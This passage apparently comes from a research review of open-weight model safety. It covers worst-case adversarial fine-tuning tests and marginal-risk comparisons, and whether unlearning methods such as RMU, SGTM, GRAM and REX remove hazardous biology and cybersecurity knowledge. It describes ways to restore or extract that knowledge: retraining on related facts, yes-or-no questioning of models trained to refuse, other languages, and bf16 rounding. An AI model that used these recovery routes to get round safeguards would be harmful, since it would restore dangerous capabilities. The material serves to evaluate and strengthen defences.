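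In practice, developers estimate this difference from benchmark scores, which reflect only part of it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored how easy each model is to run or fine-tune. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while even the compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600. Two models with the same score could therefore make a capability available to very different numbers of people. Thinking Machines says it did consider whether accessibility, customisation or the ability to handle images and sound made Inkling's harmful capabilities easier to use.

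### Matching the attacker's effort

A worst-case test is informative only about attackers who do no better than the evaluator. OpenAI's test probably covers most attackers, since few could match OpenAI's training methods. The test also assumes a seven-figure budget, which is large for this model. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost $4.2 million at two dollars an hour, so an attacker with that budget could afford a substantial share of the original computing.

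Even so, Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their specialised datasets were fairly small, their software tools were simple, and they did not try further pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges if an attacker gave it 367 attempts at each. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone who had to stay unnoticed on a live system.

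METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI's threat model assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

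METR's review also describes o3, the reference point, as close to the High threshold, and notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations. A model could therefore stay below o3 and still be near the threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not disclose them, so nobody outside the company can work out how near a model is.

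A better-funded attacker might find much more than OpenAI did, or hardly anything more. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* calls the relationship between an attacker's resources and the worst-case risk poorly understood, and offers to fund work on it. A developer would need results from several budgets to see whether dangerous capability was levelling off or still rising when the test stopped.

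### Whether the comparison models are safe

Low marginal risk does not mean that a model is safe, because a new model also adds little risk when existing models are already dangerous. When Casper and colleagues wrote, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Nobody had published comparable results for the models OpenAI compared it with.

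OpenAI did not retrain those rival models itself because, it says, it lacked the capacity. Retraining would presumably have raised their scores and made gpt-oss look less exceptional, so leaving it out makes OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk more cautious. But it also means the comparison doesn't show how dangerous the rival models could become.

The comparison also depends on when the developer makes it. OpenAI's main open-weight comparison was at first DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the tests, and OpenAI found in follow-up comparisons that they were competitive with the retrained model. The marginal risk of gpt-oss had fallen, although gpt-oss was no safer. If developers judge releases by marginal risk, one careless release therefore makes the next easier to justify.

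One remedy is to allow comparisons only with models that have themselves passed a test. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* does this for one requirement. A signatory may skip independent outside evaluation on the grounds that its model is "similarly safe" to another, but only if the other model has already been shown to comply. OpenAI's comparison was not subject to such a condition.

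### Small additions that accumulate

Suppose that each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the best one before it on a test of hazardous skills, and that every developer considers three points negligible. After ten releases, the best public model scores 30 points higher, though no single release looked reckless. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a rule that compares each model only with that baseline never measures the total increase.

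The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this, and Wallace and colleagues make the same point about their own method. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of modest releases does not bring open-weight models to a High or critical level. Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold.

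A fixed ceiling solves most of the accumulation problem if the developer keeps to it. OpenAI's High threshold was such a ceiling, and it would apply to the tenth model in the example whatever the ninth could do. Thinking Machines relied more on comparison with other models. It says that Inkling is not among the most capable models, so its decision was mainly about incremental risk. Its conclusion is therefore more vulnerable to the accumulation problem than OpenAI's.

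### The reply from supporters of removal

Supporters of removal can accept that safeguards often fail but still find this approach inadequate, because it can only clear or block a release. If a model fails the test, the developer learns that it shouldn't publish the weights, but not how to make a version it could publish. In Concordia AI and Z.AI's scheme, a model that crosses a red line stays unreleased until it is re-evaluated. For less severe risks, they suggest restricted or staged access, which still keeps the weights from the public for the time being.

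The objection becomes stronger as models improve. Wallace and colleagues, whose study is the leading one in favour of worst-case testing, expect that even small open-weight models may reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace. They think safe releases will then probably require new methods, and they support research on safeguards in the weights, such as the tamper-resistant training developed by Tamirisa and colleagues. Thinking Machines also hopes to separate dangerous knowledge from general intelligence, but warns that a capable model might deduce what its developer had filtered from the data.

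Supporters can also argue that a rule of giving no credit treats data filtering no better than refusal training, even though, as Concordia AI and Z.AI point out, nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. But developers need to test whether filtering has kept the model from learning it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered hazardous text from the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general ability whose biology data was not reduced in the same way. This is weak evidence against thorough filtering, since about half of the data from those datasets remained.

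A developer can combine the two approaches by running the worst-case test on the restricted variant. The result would then reflect any protection that survived retraining, so a model that failed in its full form might pass without the hazardous component. To show that it passes, researchers would have to attack restricted variants much harder than they usually do. The large attacks in *Deep Ignorance* each used about 34 processor-hours, while a million dollars would buy 500,000 processor-hours at two dollars each.

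## How to tell whether a capability is gone or only hidden

A model can score badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and still hold most of that knowledge. Suppose a developer tries to make a model forget that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. Afterwards, the model might name the wrong city when asked but still pick Ottawa from a list. It might fail with the list too, but pick Ottawa again after some training on the capitals of other countries. Or its weights might hold nothing that anyone could use to recover the fact, so a user would have to teach it again. A developer who only asks for the capital can't tell these three cases apart, and the model has lost the fact only in the third.

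### What it means for a fact to be gone

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Imagine training a second model in a world where the answer is 1949, then making both models unlearn the date. If the unlearning worked, nobody could tell from the final weights which world a model came from. In symbols,

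I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the right answer, θ is the trained weights and U is the unlearning procedure. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge. Nobody can check it directly on a large model, because that would take many training runs in which the fact varied. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) concludes that there is "no true oracle for parametric knowledge", meaning no perfect reference for what a model's weights hold. The ideal reference would be a model trained from scratch on text proven to leave out the subject, but this is hard to prove for any real subject.

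*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a looser standard. It treats knowledge as concealed if some prompt, password or trigger can bring it back, and as erased if none can. RMU and negative preference optimisation both count as erasure by this standard, although the paper says light fine-tuning can restore some of what they remove. The standard may be sensible for a hosted model. For published weights, it would count some knowledge as erased even though a user could recover it with a little training.

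### Looking at internal states

Researchers sometimes look for hidden knowledge with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from the model's hidden states. Li and colleagues trained probes at every layer of their unlearned models, using half of their biology and cybersecurity questions for training and the other half for testing. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues interpreted as evidence that unlearning had done more than mask the knowledge. But when they unlearned cybersecurity in another model, Mistral-7B, and then fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text, the model's score recovered.

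Deeb and Roger explain that probes can find information in a model's hidden states but can miss information in its weights. RMU scrambles the hidden states on hazardous text, so a probe that reads them will probably fail even if the weights still hold much of what the model needs to produce the correct states.

The opposite can happen when a method mainly affects the model's last stage, which turns hidden states into words. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues mathematically that the output can then contain almost no information about a fact while the hidden states still contain a good deal. A successful probe is therefore good evidence that knowledge remains, but a failed one is weak evidence that it has gone.

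### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Another approach is to retrain the model on the removed facts and see how quickly they return. But this training also teaches the facts, so if a model answers correctly after 100 steps, it may have already had the answers in its weights or may have just learned them. Deeb and Roger also point out that there is no reliable baseline for how many steps would indicate hidden knowledge.

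Their solution is to retrain on some of the removed facts and test on others. They use facts that are almost unrelated, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. After making a model unlearn all of them, they divide the facts into five groups of 157, retrain the model on four groups and test it on the fifth.

If retraining on the first four groups of facts raises accuracy on the fifth, the answers to the fifth must still have been in the weights. The retraining cannot have supplied them, because the facts are unrelated. For example, nobody could work out when Juan Carlos became king from the release date of an arcade game. Retraining on the four groups apparently undoes whatever was blocking access to all five.

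This reasoning fails if the facts overlap, so Deeb and Roger checked it with randomly generated names and birth years. A model that had never seen these facts scored at most 31.2% on the untouched group after the same kind of retraining. The questions had four choices, so guessing would score 25%. The margin of error was up to about 5.5 points, and 31.2% was the best result from several training settings, so the retraining helped the model little or not at all with birth years it had never learned.

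The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three kinds of knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, academic facts from MMLU, and WMDP questions. Deeb and Roger tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. They made the model unlearn facts written as ordinary sentences but tested it with multiple-choice questions, so the results did not depend on a single wording. They then calculated

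recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the untouched facts after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining)

Among versions that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on knowledge they were supposed to keep, the recovery rate on pretrained facts was at least 88% for every method. This rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing raises both the original model's score and the score after recovery. If the original model scored 70%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62% after recovery, or 81% of the original's above-chance accuracy. Even so, most of the knowledge had evidently survived.

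Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the knowledge meant to be kept fell to 25%, but retraining still restored much of the accuracy on historical dates. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU-edited Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had released.

To check whether the test could detect hidden knowledge, the researchers built a model that certainly contained some. They trained only the first half of its layers on invented birthdays, until it scored 98%. They then made it unlearn those birthdays by changing only the second half, so the layers that had learned them did not change. Accuracy fell to 35%, but retraining on some of the birthdays quickly raised it to 83% on the others.

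The results were different when Deeb and Roger taught the model birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then used each method to remove them. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%, not far above chance. Facts from a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, which is a reason for caution about results on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, because models usually learn its biographies by fine-tuning. The birthday result also depended on clean data. Retraining did recover the information with an earlier version of the dataset, in which a few names had accidentally appeared twice with different birthdays.

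### When the retraining test finds nothing

A large rise in accuracy on the untouched facts is strong evidence that the model still stored them, but the absence of a rise does not prove that they were gone. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, restoring access to some facts would do little to restore the rest. Deeb and Roger describe their test as stricter than earlier ones, but not as a guarantee. The result also depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searches for good training settings. Deeb and Roger had to search more widely to recover the facts from a model trained to resist fine-tuning.

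Suitable facts are also hard to find. Many WMDP questions repeat a fact from another question or test a skill, such as working out what a piece of code will do. To get a set with little overlap, Deeb and Roger cut the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity to 785. Most of the questions they discarded were probably fine, but their filter had to be strict. They left out chemistry.

The test does not work for skills, because nobody can divide a skill like programming into hundreds of pieces so separate that practising some doesn't help with the rest. To find out whether a model has lost a skill, researchers have to measure its performance. When Proud and Fram tried to remove the ability to program in Perl, for example, they ran the programs that the edited models wrote.

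### Asking the question in another form

Some hidden knowledge can be detected without retraining the model. Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about geography, and to name a plausible wrong place if someone removed the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, including one about the capital of Canada.

The researchers then had a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, propose possible answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa. They asked the refusing models a separate yes-or-no question about each one and selected the candidate for which the model most favoured "yes" over "no". When the true answer was among the candidates, this method selected it 90.8% of the time on average for the refusing models, compared with 96.2% for the original Qwen3-8B. The training had stopped the models from stating the answers but left most of their ability to recognise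 them.

However, this way of questioning gave no advantage over asking the small model directly. Across all 159 questions, including those where the true answer was missing from the list, the refusing models were right 83.7% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the small model's majority answer. Proud and Fram had also looked at some of the questions while planning the experiment. The experiment shows that a refusal is poor evidence of ignorance, but not that anyone could get more out of the refusing models than out of a weaker model that answers freely. The result might be different for specialised knowledge that a small model lacks, though the small model would then also be worse at proposing the right candidate.

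Refusal training does not aim to remove knowledge, so the RMU results are more informative. Proud and Fram made 24 RMU edits to the geography knowledge of two Qwen3 models, at three different depths. They tested the edited models by ranking possible answers by how likely the model was to complete a sentence with them, and by asking a yes-or-no question about each answer. In the eight edits at the deepest layer, accuracy was 47–60% on the ranking test but 100% on the yes-or-no test in every run.

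An evaluator who used only sentence completion would have concluded that these edits had removed a good deal of knowledge. None of the 24 was usable, because they all damaged other abilities more than the researchers allowed. Yet even an edit that does that much damage can leave every tested fact recognisable.

Five defended models showed a similar gap in a test on film directors. After an attack that removed their refusals, they named the right director at most 46% of the time but ranked that director first among four options 94–99% of the time. This comparison is weaker because the two tests used different questions and the researchers had selected attacks that kept recognition high.

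Testing in other languages can also reveal hidden knowledge. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) used negative preference optimisation to remove facts in several languages. For each of the eight languages it checked, the model could no longer give some facts in that language but could still give them in languages left out of the unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearning mainly suppressed the usual form of an answer and left the fact largely intact.

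A developer should therefore test a restricted variant with several question formats, in more than one language, and judge the removal by the highest score. An average would hide the one format in which the knowledge is still easy to reach.

### Testing the released file

The model that a developer tests may also differ slightly from the one it publishes. Training software usually keeps weights as 32-bit numbers, but developers often save and release them in bf16, a 16-bit format. This halves the file size and rounds every weight to the nearest bf16 value. Proud and Fram found that the rounding can erase small edits.

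The bf16 format has only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Between 2⁻⁷ (0.0078) and 2⁻⁶ (0.0156), neighbouring values are 0.000061 apart, so a weight of about 0.0123 might be stored as 0.012329. If unlearning adds 0.00001 to this weight, the result is 0.012339. The change is less than half a step, so saving the model in bf16 rounds the weight back to 0.012329 and the edit is lost. If unlearning adds 0.0001 instead, the result is 0.012429, which rounds to 0.012451. This is two steps above the original value, so the edit is kept and becomes slightly larger.

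Rounding the weights to a lower precision for release generally erases any change smaller than about 0.2–0.4% of a weight's size. Unlearning often consists of many tiny changes, because developers want to avoid damaging other skills, so it could pass tests at 32-bit precision and be considerably weaker in the public file.

Proud and Fram saw signs of this when they used two unlearning methods related to gradient ascent. Both made the target text less probable, but the drop was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copies than in the 32-bit models they came from. They ran each method only once. The 16-bit tests also used 16-bit arithmetic, so rounding the stored weights may not explain the whole difference. A follow-up with four methods was inconclusive.

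The evidence was clearer for recovery. Proud and Fram retrained a model from their Perl experiment in 20 ways, 13 of which brought back a measurable amount of the skill in every repeat. After the gentlest retraining, 82% of the recovery disappeared when they evaluated the model in 16 bits, though the uncertainty ranged from about half to all of it. After stronger retraining, almost all of the recovery remained. Rounding is therefore no defence, but it can make an attack look weaker or stronger than it would be in practice, depending on which format the evaluator tests.

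The only dependable check is to run the exact files that the developer will release, with the software settings that users will have. Counting the changed weights is unreliable, because in eight other fine-tuned models rounding erased 37–41% of the intended changes but hardly altered the models' behaviour. The developer should also test common compressed versions, since many users compress models further to save memory, and Proud and Fram cite earlier work in which compression undid some unlearning.

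### What WMDP leaves unmeasured

Even if a model reliably failed every WMDP question in every format, this would show only that it lacked the knowledge those questions test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a multiple-choice test may miss dangers that appear only when a model works through a whole task. They also note that many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. A model may have answered some of these from memory rather than from an understanding of the subject. Removing those memories could lower the score a lot while leaving much of the model's understanding in place.

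An edit could also lower the score without removing any knowledge of biology, by disrupting test-taking shortcuts like those that O'Brien and colleagues found. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a small Google model got 172 of the biology questions right whichever of the 24 orders the options were in. When the researchers showed it only the options, it still got 39 of those 172 right in every order. Options such as "all of the above" were usually correct, and the model tended to choose them.

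Current developers use WMDP alongside other tests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the safety testing of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model. Beam scored 62.4% on the WMDP chemistry questions, but Reflection cautions that these questions do not show whether a model can apply its knowledge to a task with several steps. For biology, Reflection tested Beam on laboratory troubleshooting and on agentic tasks, in which it used software tools to complete a series of steps.

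Beam's results suggest that a model can rank high on knowledge but low on practical ability. It had the highest score of 13 open-weight models on a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, although the top five were within a point of each other. It came eleventh on both agent tasks, which involved designing DNA sequences. Each task had only ten sequences, so the rankings are rough, but a developer that looked only at the knowledge test would have been misled about how Beam compared with other models.

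Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific training. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model, to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory project in five hours. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but a trial this small could easily miss a modest effect, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

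Larger trials have produced mixed results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to AI models were right over 17% of the time on computer-based biology problems, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices on real laboratory work. Access to AI did not help them complete the main sequence of tasks, and the researchers warn that strong scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory.

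These trials compared people with and without AI, or with different models. Researchers could measure what a removal achieves by running the same kind of trial with the full model and the restricted variant. Jin and colleagues and Tamirisa and colleagues instead used WMDP questions to measure the removal of hazardous biology. A practical trial would be slow and expensive, and it might be inconclusive. In the laboratory trial, so few people in either group completed the main tasks that a real difference would have been hard to detect.

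## How much fine-tuning brings a capability back

A restricted variant that fails every test of hazardous knowledge at release can still regain the capability after more training. Someone may restore it deliberately through adversarial fine-tuning, or it may return accidentally during standard post-training. Ordinary instruction data contains little or nothing about the removed subject, so a model that stays restricted after standard post-training may still regain the capability quickly under adversarial fine-tuning.

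### Pruned neurons and early unlearning methods

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, showed early on that a model can quickly regain a capability removed by deleting neurons. They trained DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter language model, to pick out names in text, such as those of people and places. They ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, then set the weights of the top half to zero. The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses names or marks the wrong words, dropped from 0.937 to 0.034. Two more passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915, and eight brought it to 0.928.

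The skill came back in a different form. Place names had mostly activated neurons in the later layers, but after retraining they activated more neurons in the earlier ones. Many of these neurons had already responded to related concepts, and they kept some of that role when they began responding to place names. So if a developer prunes the neurons responsible for a capability, the remaining neurons may still be able to learn it.

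This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it may appear. The retraining data taught the task directly, and the original training had taken only three passes, so two passes of retraining were not a small amount. For comparison, Lo and colleagues also pruned random neurons in another small model, DistilGPT2. Its F1 score fell from 0.443 to 0.219 and recovered to only 0.330 after two passes, though it exceeded the original score after eight. Recovery was faster when they pruned the place-name neurons, but this may be partly because that pruning had done less damage.

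Unlearning has held up equally poorly against fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone leading unlearning methods within dozens of steps, and that longer-lasting methods tend to substantially reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. Defences against fine-tuning have also failed against attacks that need no training, so even if fine-tuning restored a capability very slowly, the model would not be completely protected.

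### SGTM, RMU and data filtering

SGTM, which trains chosen neurons and attention heads on the hazardous subject and then deletes them, did much better than RMU in a direct comparison. Shilov and colleagues tested four versions of their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model. They removed biology knowledge from one with SGTM and from another with RMU. They trained the other two on filtered data, one using the weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and the other using the strict filter, which also dropped related sciences.

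They then fine-tuned all the weights of each version on text that was half biology, and counted the steps until the model predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model trained on the full dataset. Each step included about 260,000 tokens of biology. The last column of the table compares the amount of biology text used with the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the original dataset.

| Version | Steps to full recovery | Biology tokens | Share of the dataset's biology |
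|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | about 10% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

SGTM therefore withstood seven times as much fine-tuning as RMU, measured in either steps or tokens. The comparison with filtering matters more, because it is good evidence that little usable biology remained in the SGTM model's other weights. The filtered models had never trained on the articles labelled as biology, so they had to learn most of the subject from new text. The SGTM model had trained on all of those articles, but after the deletion it needed just as much text to relearn the subject.

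SGTM's model was slightly worse in general, so it may simply have been a slower learner. To check this, Shilov and colleagues ran the same attack on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, chosen to match SGTM's general performance. SGTM still took about as long as the weak filter to recover fully. It stayed ahead of the strict filter for only about the first 100 steps.

In the matched comparison, SGTM's model at first improved at biology faster than the weakly filtered one, and the two curves met only later. Shilov and colleagues think the deletion removed some of the knowledge only superficially. An attacker who needs only part of a capability would benefit from this early improvement, which a count of steps to full recovery does not reflect.

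### GRAM, LoRA and MaxEnt

The GRAM experiments used a different unlearning method, MaxEnt, as the comparison. MaxEnt fine-tunes a finished model to make its predictions on the target text as uncertain as possible, while a second loss term preserves its performance on everything else. To make the comparison fair, Roland and colleagues ran MaxEnt for 2,000 steps and tuned its settings separately for each combination of subjects.

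The attack on each children's-story model was 75 steps of training on 128 passages per removed topic. The table gives the compute ratio on removed topics, where 1 means the model is as good as one trained on all the stories. The last column gives the share of the removal that survived the attack, calculated as (1 − ratio after) / (1 − ratio before).

| Method | Before the attack | After the attack | Removal kept |
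|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 62% |
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 59% |
| LoRA | 0.69 | 0.77 | 73% |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 11% |

The results for GRAM and filtering are too close to tell apart. LoRA's higher figure may partly reflect a weaker model, since its ratio on general stories was 0.84, compared with 0.94 for GRAM. MaxEnt removed the least capability, and fine-tuning restored nearly all of it. The exact share is uncertain because MaxEnt's results varied more between runs, but the capability clearly returned to about the level of a model that had never undergone unlearning.

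GRAM's resistance depends on how the developer trains it. The ratio after the attack was 0.78 when text on the removable topics never updated the core, and 0.97, almost as high as MaxEnt's, when it always did. Letting this text update the core therefore improves the full model but also makes the public version easier to restore. Increasing the number of removable topics from 4 to 20, with the total amount of specialised text held constant, had a smaller effect. The ratio after the attack rose modestly, within a range of about 0.71 to 0.84.

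Roland and colleagues attacked the 800-million-parameter models by fine-tuning them on 512 passages from each removed subject, with up to 200 passes over the passages. They recorded the attacker's best performance at any point, which is a stricter test than using the final result. Filtering, LoRA and GRAM all resisted well, while the attack mostly reversed MaxEnt's unlearning. Roland and colleagues conclude that GRAM resists fine-tuning substantially better than unlearning does. However, MaxEnt was the only unlearning method they tested, and it was not designed to withstand fine-tuning. They did not compare GRAM with UNDO, the distillation method that Lee and colleagues designed to withstand it.

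### How model size affects the attack

Roland and colleagues repeated the attack on models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that it restored less of the removed capability in the larger ones. In the largest, the ratio after the attack was close to the ratio before it. Filtering, LoRA and GRAM all showed this pattern, which Roland and colleagues present as encouraging for bigger models.

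However, the attacker used the same half a million tokens at every model size, while the training data grew with the model. The 50-million-parameter model's training data included about 2.4 million tokens on each specialised subject, so the attack was about 22% of that size. The 5-billion-parameter model's data included about 248 million tokens on each subject, so the same attack was only 0.2% of that size. The attacker would have needed about 54 million tokens on each subject to keep the proportion constant. Roland and colleagues expected the attack to weaken for this reason, so the trend is not clear evidence that larger models are harder to restore.

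A fixed sample may still be the more realistic test if good text on a hazardous subject is scarce. An attacker with only half a million useful tokens would do worse against the larger models. If the text is plentiful, the attacker can use more of it on a larger model, so the trend is little reason for reassurance. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need to obtain training data would limit attackers.

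### REX after standard post-training

In the REX experiments, Jin and colleagues tested standard post-training by fine-tuning all the weights of each restricted model for 500 steps. They used the same 250 million tokens of instructions and answers for each model, with life-science material removed. Fine-tuning raised the biology score of the Qwen3.5 model treated with ordinary RMU from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. It raised the score of the model treated with REX from 32.4% to 42.8%.

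Ordinary training restored the RMU-edited model's access to biology knowledge, even though the instruction data should have taught it almost no biology. The knowledge must therefore still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger reasoned the same way when they retrained models on some removed facts and tested them on others. A business that fine-tunes an RMU-edited model for customer service could accidentally restore its hazardous knowledge.

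REX started from a lower score than RMU, so the final scores alone don't show which removal lasted better. Jin and colleagues therefore calculate a kept share, the fraction of the original removal that is still there after training:

kept share = (W_B − W_after) / (W_B − W_before)

where W_B is the original model's WMDP score, and the other two are the restricted model's scores before and after post-training. For biology in Qwen3.5, the calculation is

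REX: (83.2 − 42.8) / (83.2 − 32.4) = 40.4 / 50.8, or about 80%

RMU: (83.2 − 78.3) / (83.2 − 44.1) = 4.9 / 39.1, or about 13%

The kept share can be high even for a method that removes very little. Negative preference optimisation lowered the same model's score only from 83.2% to 76.4%, and post-training left it at 76.0%. Its kept share is therefore above 100%, even though the model retained most of its biology knowledge. The measure is useful only alongside the final score. REX did well on both, with the lowest score after post-training in all six combinations of model and subject.

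### Training with and without the removed experts

The 80% figure depends on a step that only the developer can carry out. For the model that scored 42.8%, Jin and colleagues did all the post-training with the removable experts attached, then deleted those experts. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have them and can train only the rest of the model.

Jin and colleagues also ran this version as a control, giving the excised model the same 250 million tokens of post-training without reattaching anything. Its biology score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%. The kept share is then (83.2 − 63.0) / 50.8, or about 40%, which is half the headline figure.

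The next table gives the WMDP scores, in per cent, for all six combinations. The last column gives the lowest score of any ordinary unlearning method after the same training, excluding methods that had ruined the model.

| Model and subject | REX before post-training | Trained with experts attached, then excised | Trained after excision | Best unlearning method after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
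| Qwen3.5, biology | 32.4 | 42.8 | 63.0 | 76.0 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 29.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 33.6 | 41.3 | 55.7 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 28.2 | 27.3 | 35.9 | 40.6 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 26.3 | 29.8 | 35.9 | 40.1 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 29.4 | 34.0 | 35.7 | 35.5 |

Training the excised model restored more knowledge in every case than training with the experts attached. For biology, the kept share fell from 53–83% to 35–51%. REX still beat the best unlearning method in five of the six cases, but by 4 to 13 points, down from as much as 33. Its lead disappeared in the sixth case, cybersecurity in Gemma 4. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

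Post-training the excised models returned Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 almost exactly to the biology scores they had after the experts were deleted but before the RMU cleanup. Qwen3.5 had scored 62.9% at that stage and reached 63.0% after post-training, while Intern-S2 had scored 64.3% and reached 64.6%. The simplest explanation is that post-training reversed the RMU cleanup and left only the effect of the deletion. However, Gemma 4 finished at 55.7% on biology, well below the 70.2% it had scored with deletion alone, and the cybersecurity scores also stayed below their earlier levels.

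The deletion itself seems to have made a lasting difference. Jin and colleagues also post-trained the version of Qwen3.5 that had received only the RMU cleanup, and its biology score rose from 41.6% to 78.8%, almost 16 points above the excised model after the same training. The biology gap was about the same in the other two models, while the cybersecurity gap was smaller, at 2 to 9 points. Structural removal therefore reduced accidental recovery, though by much less than the comparison between 42.8% and 78.3% suggests.

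The reason attaching the experts helps so much is less clear. Jin and colleagues argue that the router keeps sending text related to the hazardous subject to the added experts, so most of the relearning happens there and disappears when the developer deletes them. That fits the final scores, but the biology runs used data with the life sciences removed, so the router should have had little such text to send. Alternatively, the attached experts may already supply what the cleanup suppressed, which leaves less error for training to correct in the remaining weights. The published scores can't distinguish these explanations.

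The procedure is still useful to a developer, who can teach the model to follow instructions and publish a version that scores 42.8%, compared with 63.0% if the excised model is post-trained directly. But the protection applies only to training before release. The 63.0% result is the nearest available estimate of the score a downloader's own training would produce, but it is inexact because the control started from the model before post-training. A downloader would start from the finished public model, and Jin and colleagues do not report training that model further.

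Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include fine-tuning on hazardous text, so REX's resistance to adversarial fine-tuning is unknown. The excised Qwen3.5 gained about 30 points from fine-tuning on data chosen to exclude the life sciences. An attacker with biology papers would probably do at least as well with less training.

### Why the attack budgets cannot be ranked

These results, from RMU's 50 steps to the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, are not directly comparable because the experiments counted different things and stopped at different points.

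| Experiment | Parameters | Amount of training | Text | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 100 million | 500 steps, 8 million tokens | Korean | Attacker's best result at each point |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Up to 350 steps, 92 million biology tokens and as many others | Biology and other subjects | Steps until full recovery |
| Roland and colleagues | 800 million | 0.5 million tokens per subject, up to 200 passes | The removed subject | Best loss reached |
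| Tamirisa and colleagues | 8 billion | Mostly 500 steps | Mainly hazardous subjects | Average WMDP score after many attacks |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Up to 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Biology | Scores on biology questions |
| Jin and colleagues | 35 billion (Qwen3.5) | 500 steps, 250 million tokens | Instructions without life sciences | WMDP score at the end |

A step is one update of the weights, and the number of tokens used per step varies widely. It was about 520,000 in the SGTM experiment, 30,000 in *Deep Ignorance* and 16,000 in the Korean experiment. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took nearly 29 times as many steps as the attack on SGTM but used only about 1.7 times as many tokens. A report that a safeguard lasted "several hundred steps" could therefore mean a few million tokens or a few hundred million.

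A model can train on the same text repeatedly, so the number of tokens it processes can be much larger than the number of distinct tokens. The attacker in the GRAM experiment had half a million tokens per subject, but with 200 passes the model could process up to 105 million, about a third of the total in *Deep Ignorance*. The distinct count indicates how much hazardous text an attacker must find, and the processed count indicates how much computing the attacker must pay for. Depending on the defence, either finding the text or paying for the computing could be harder.

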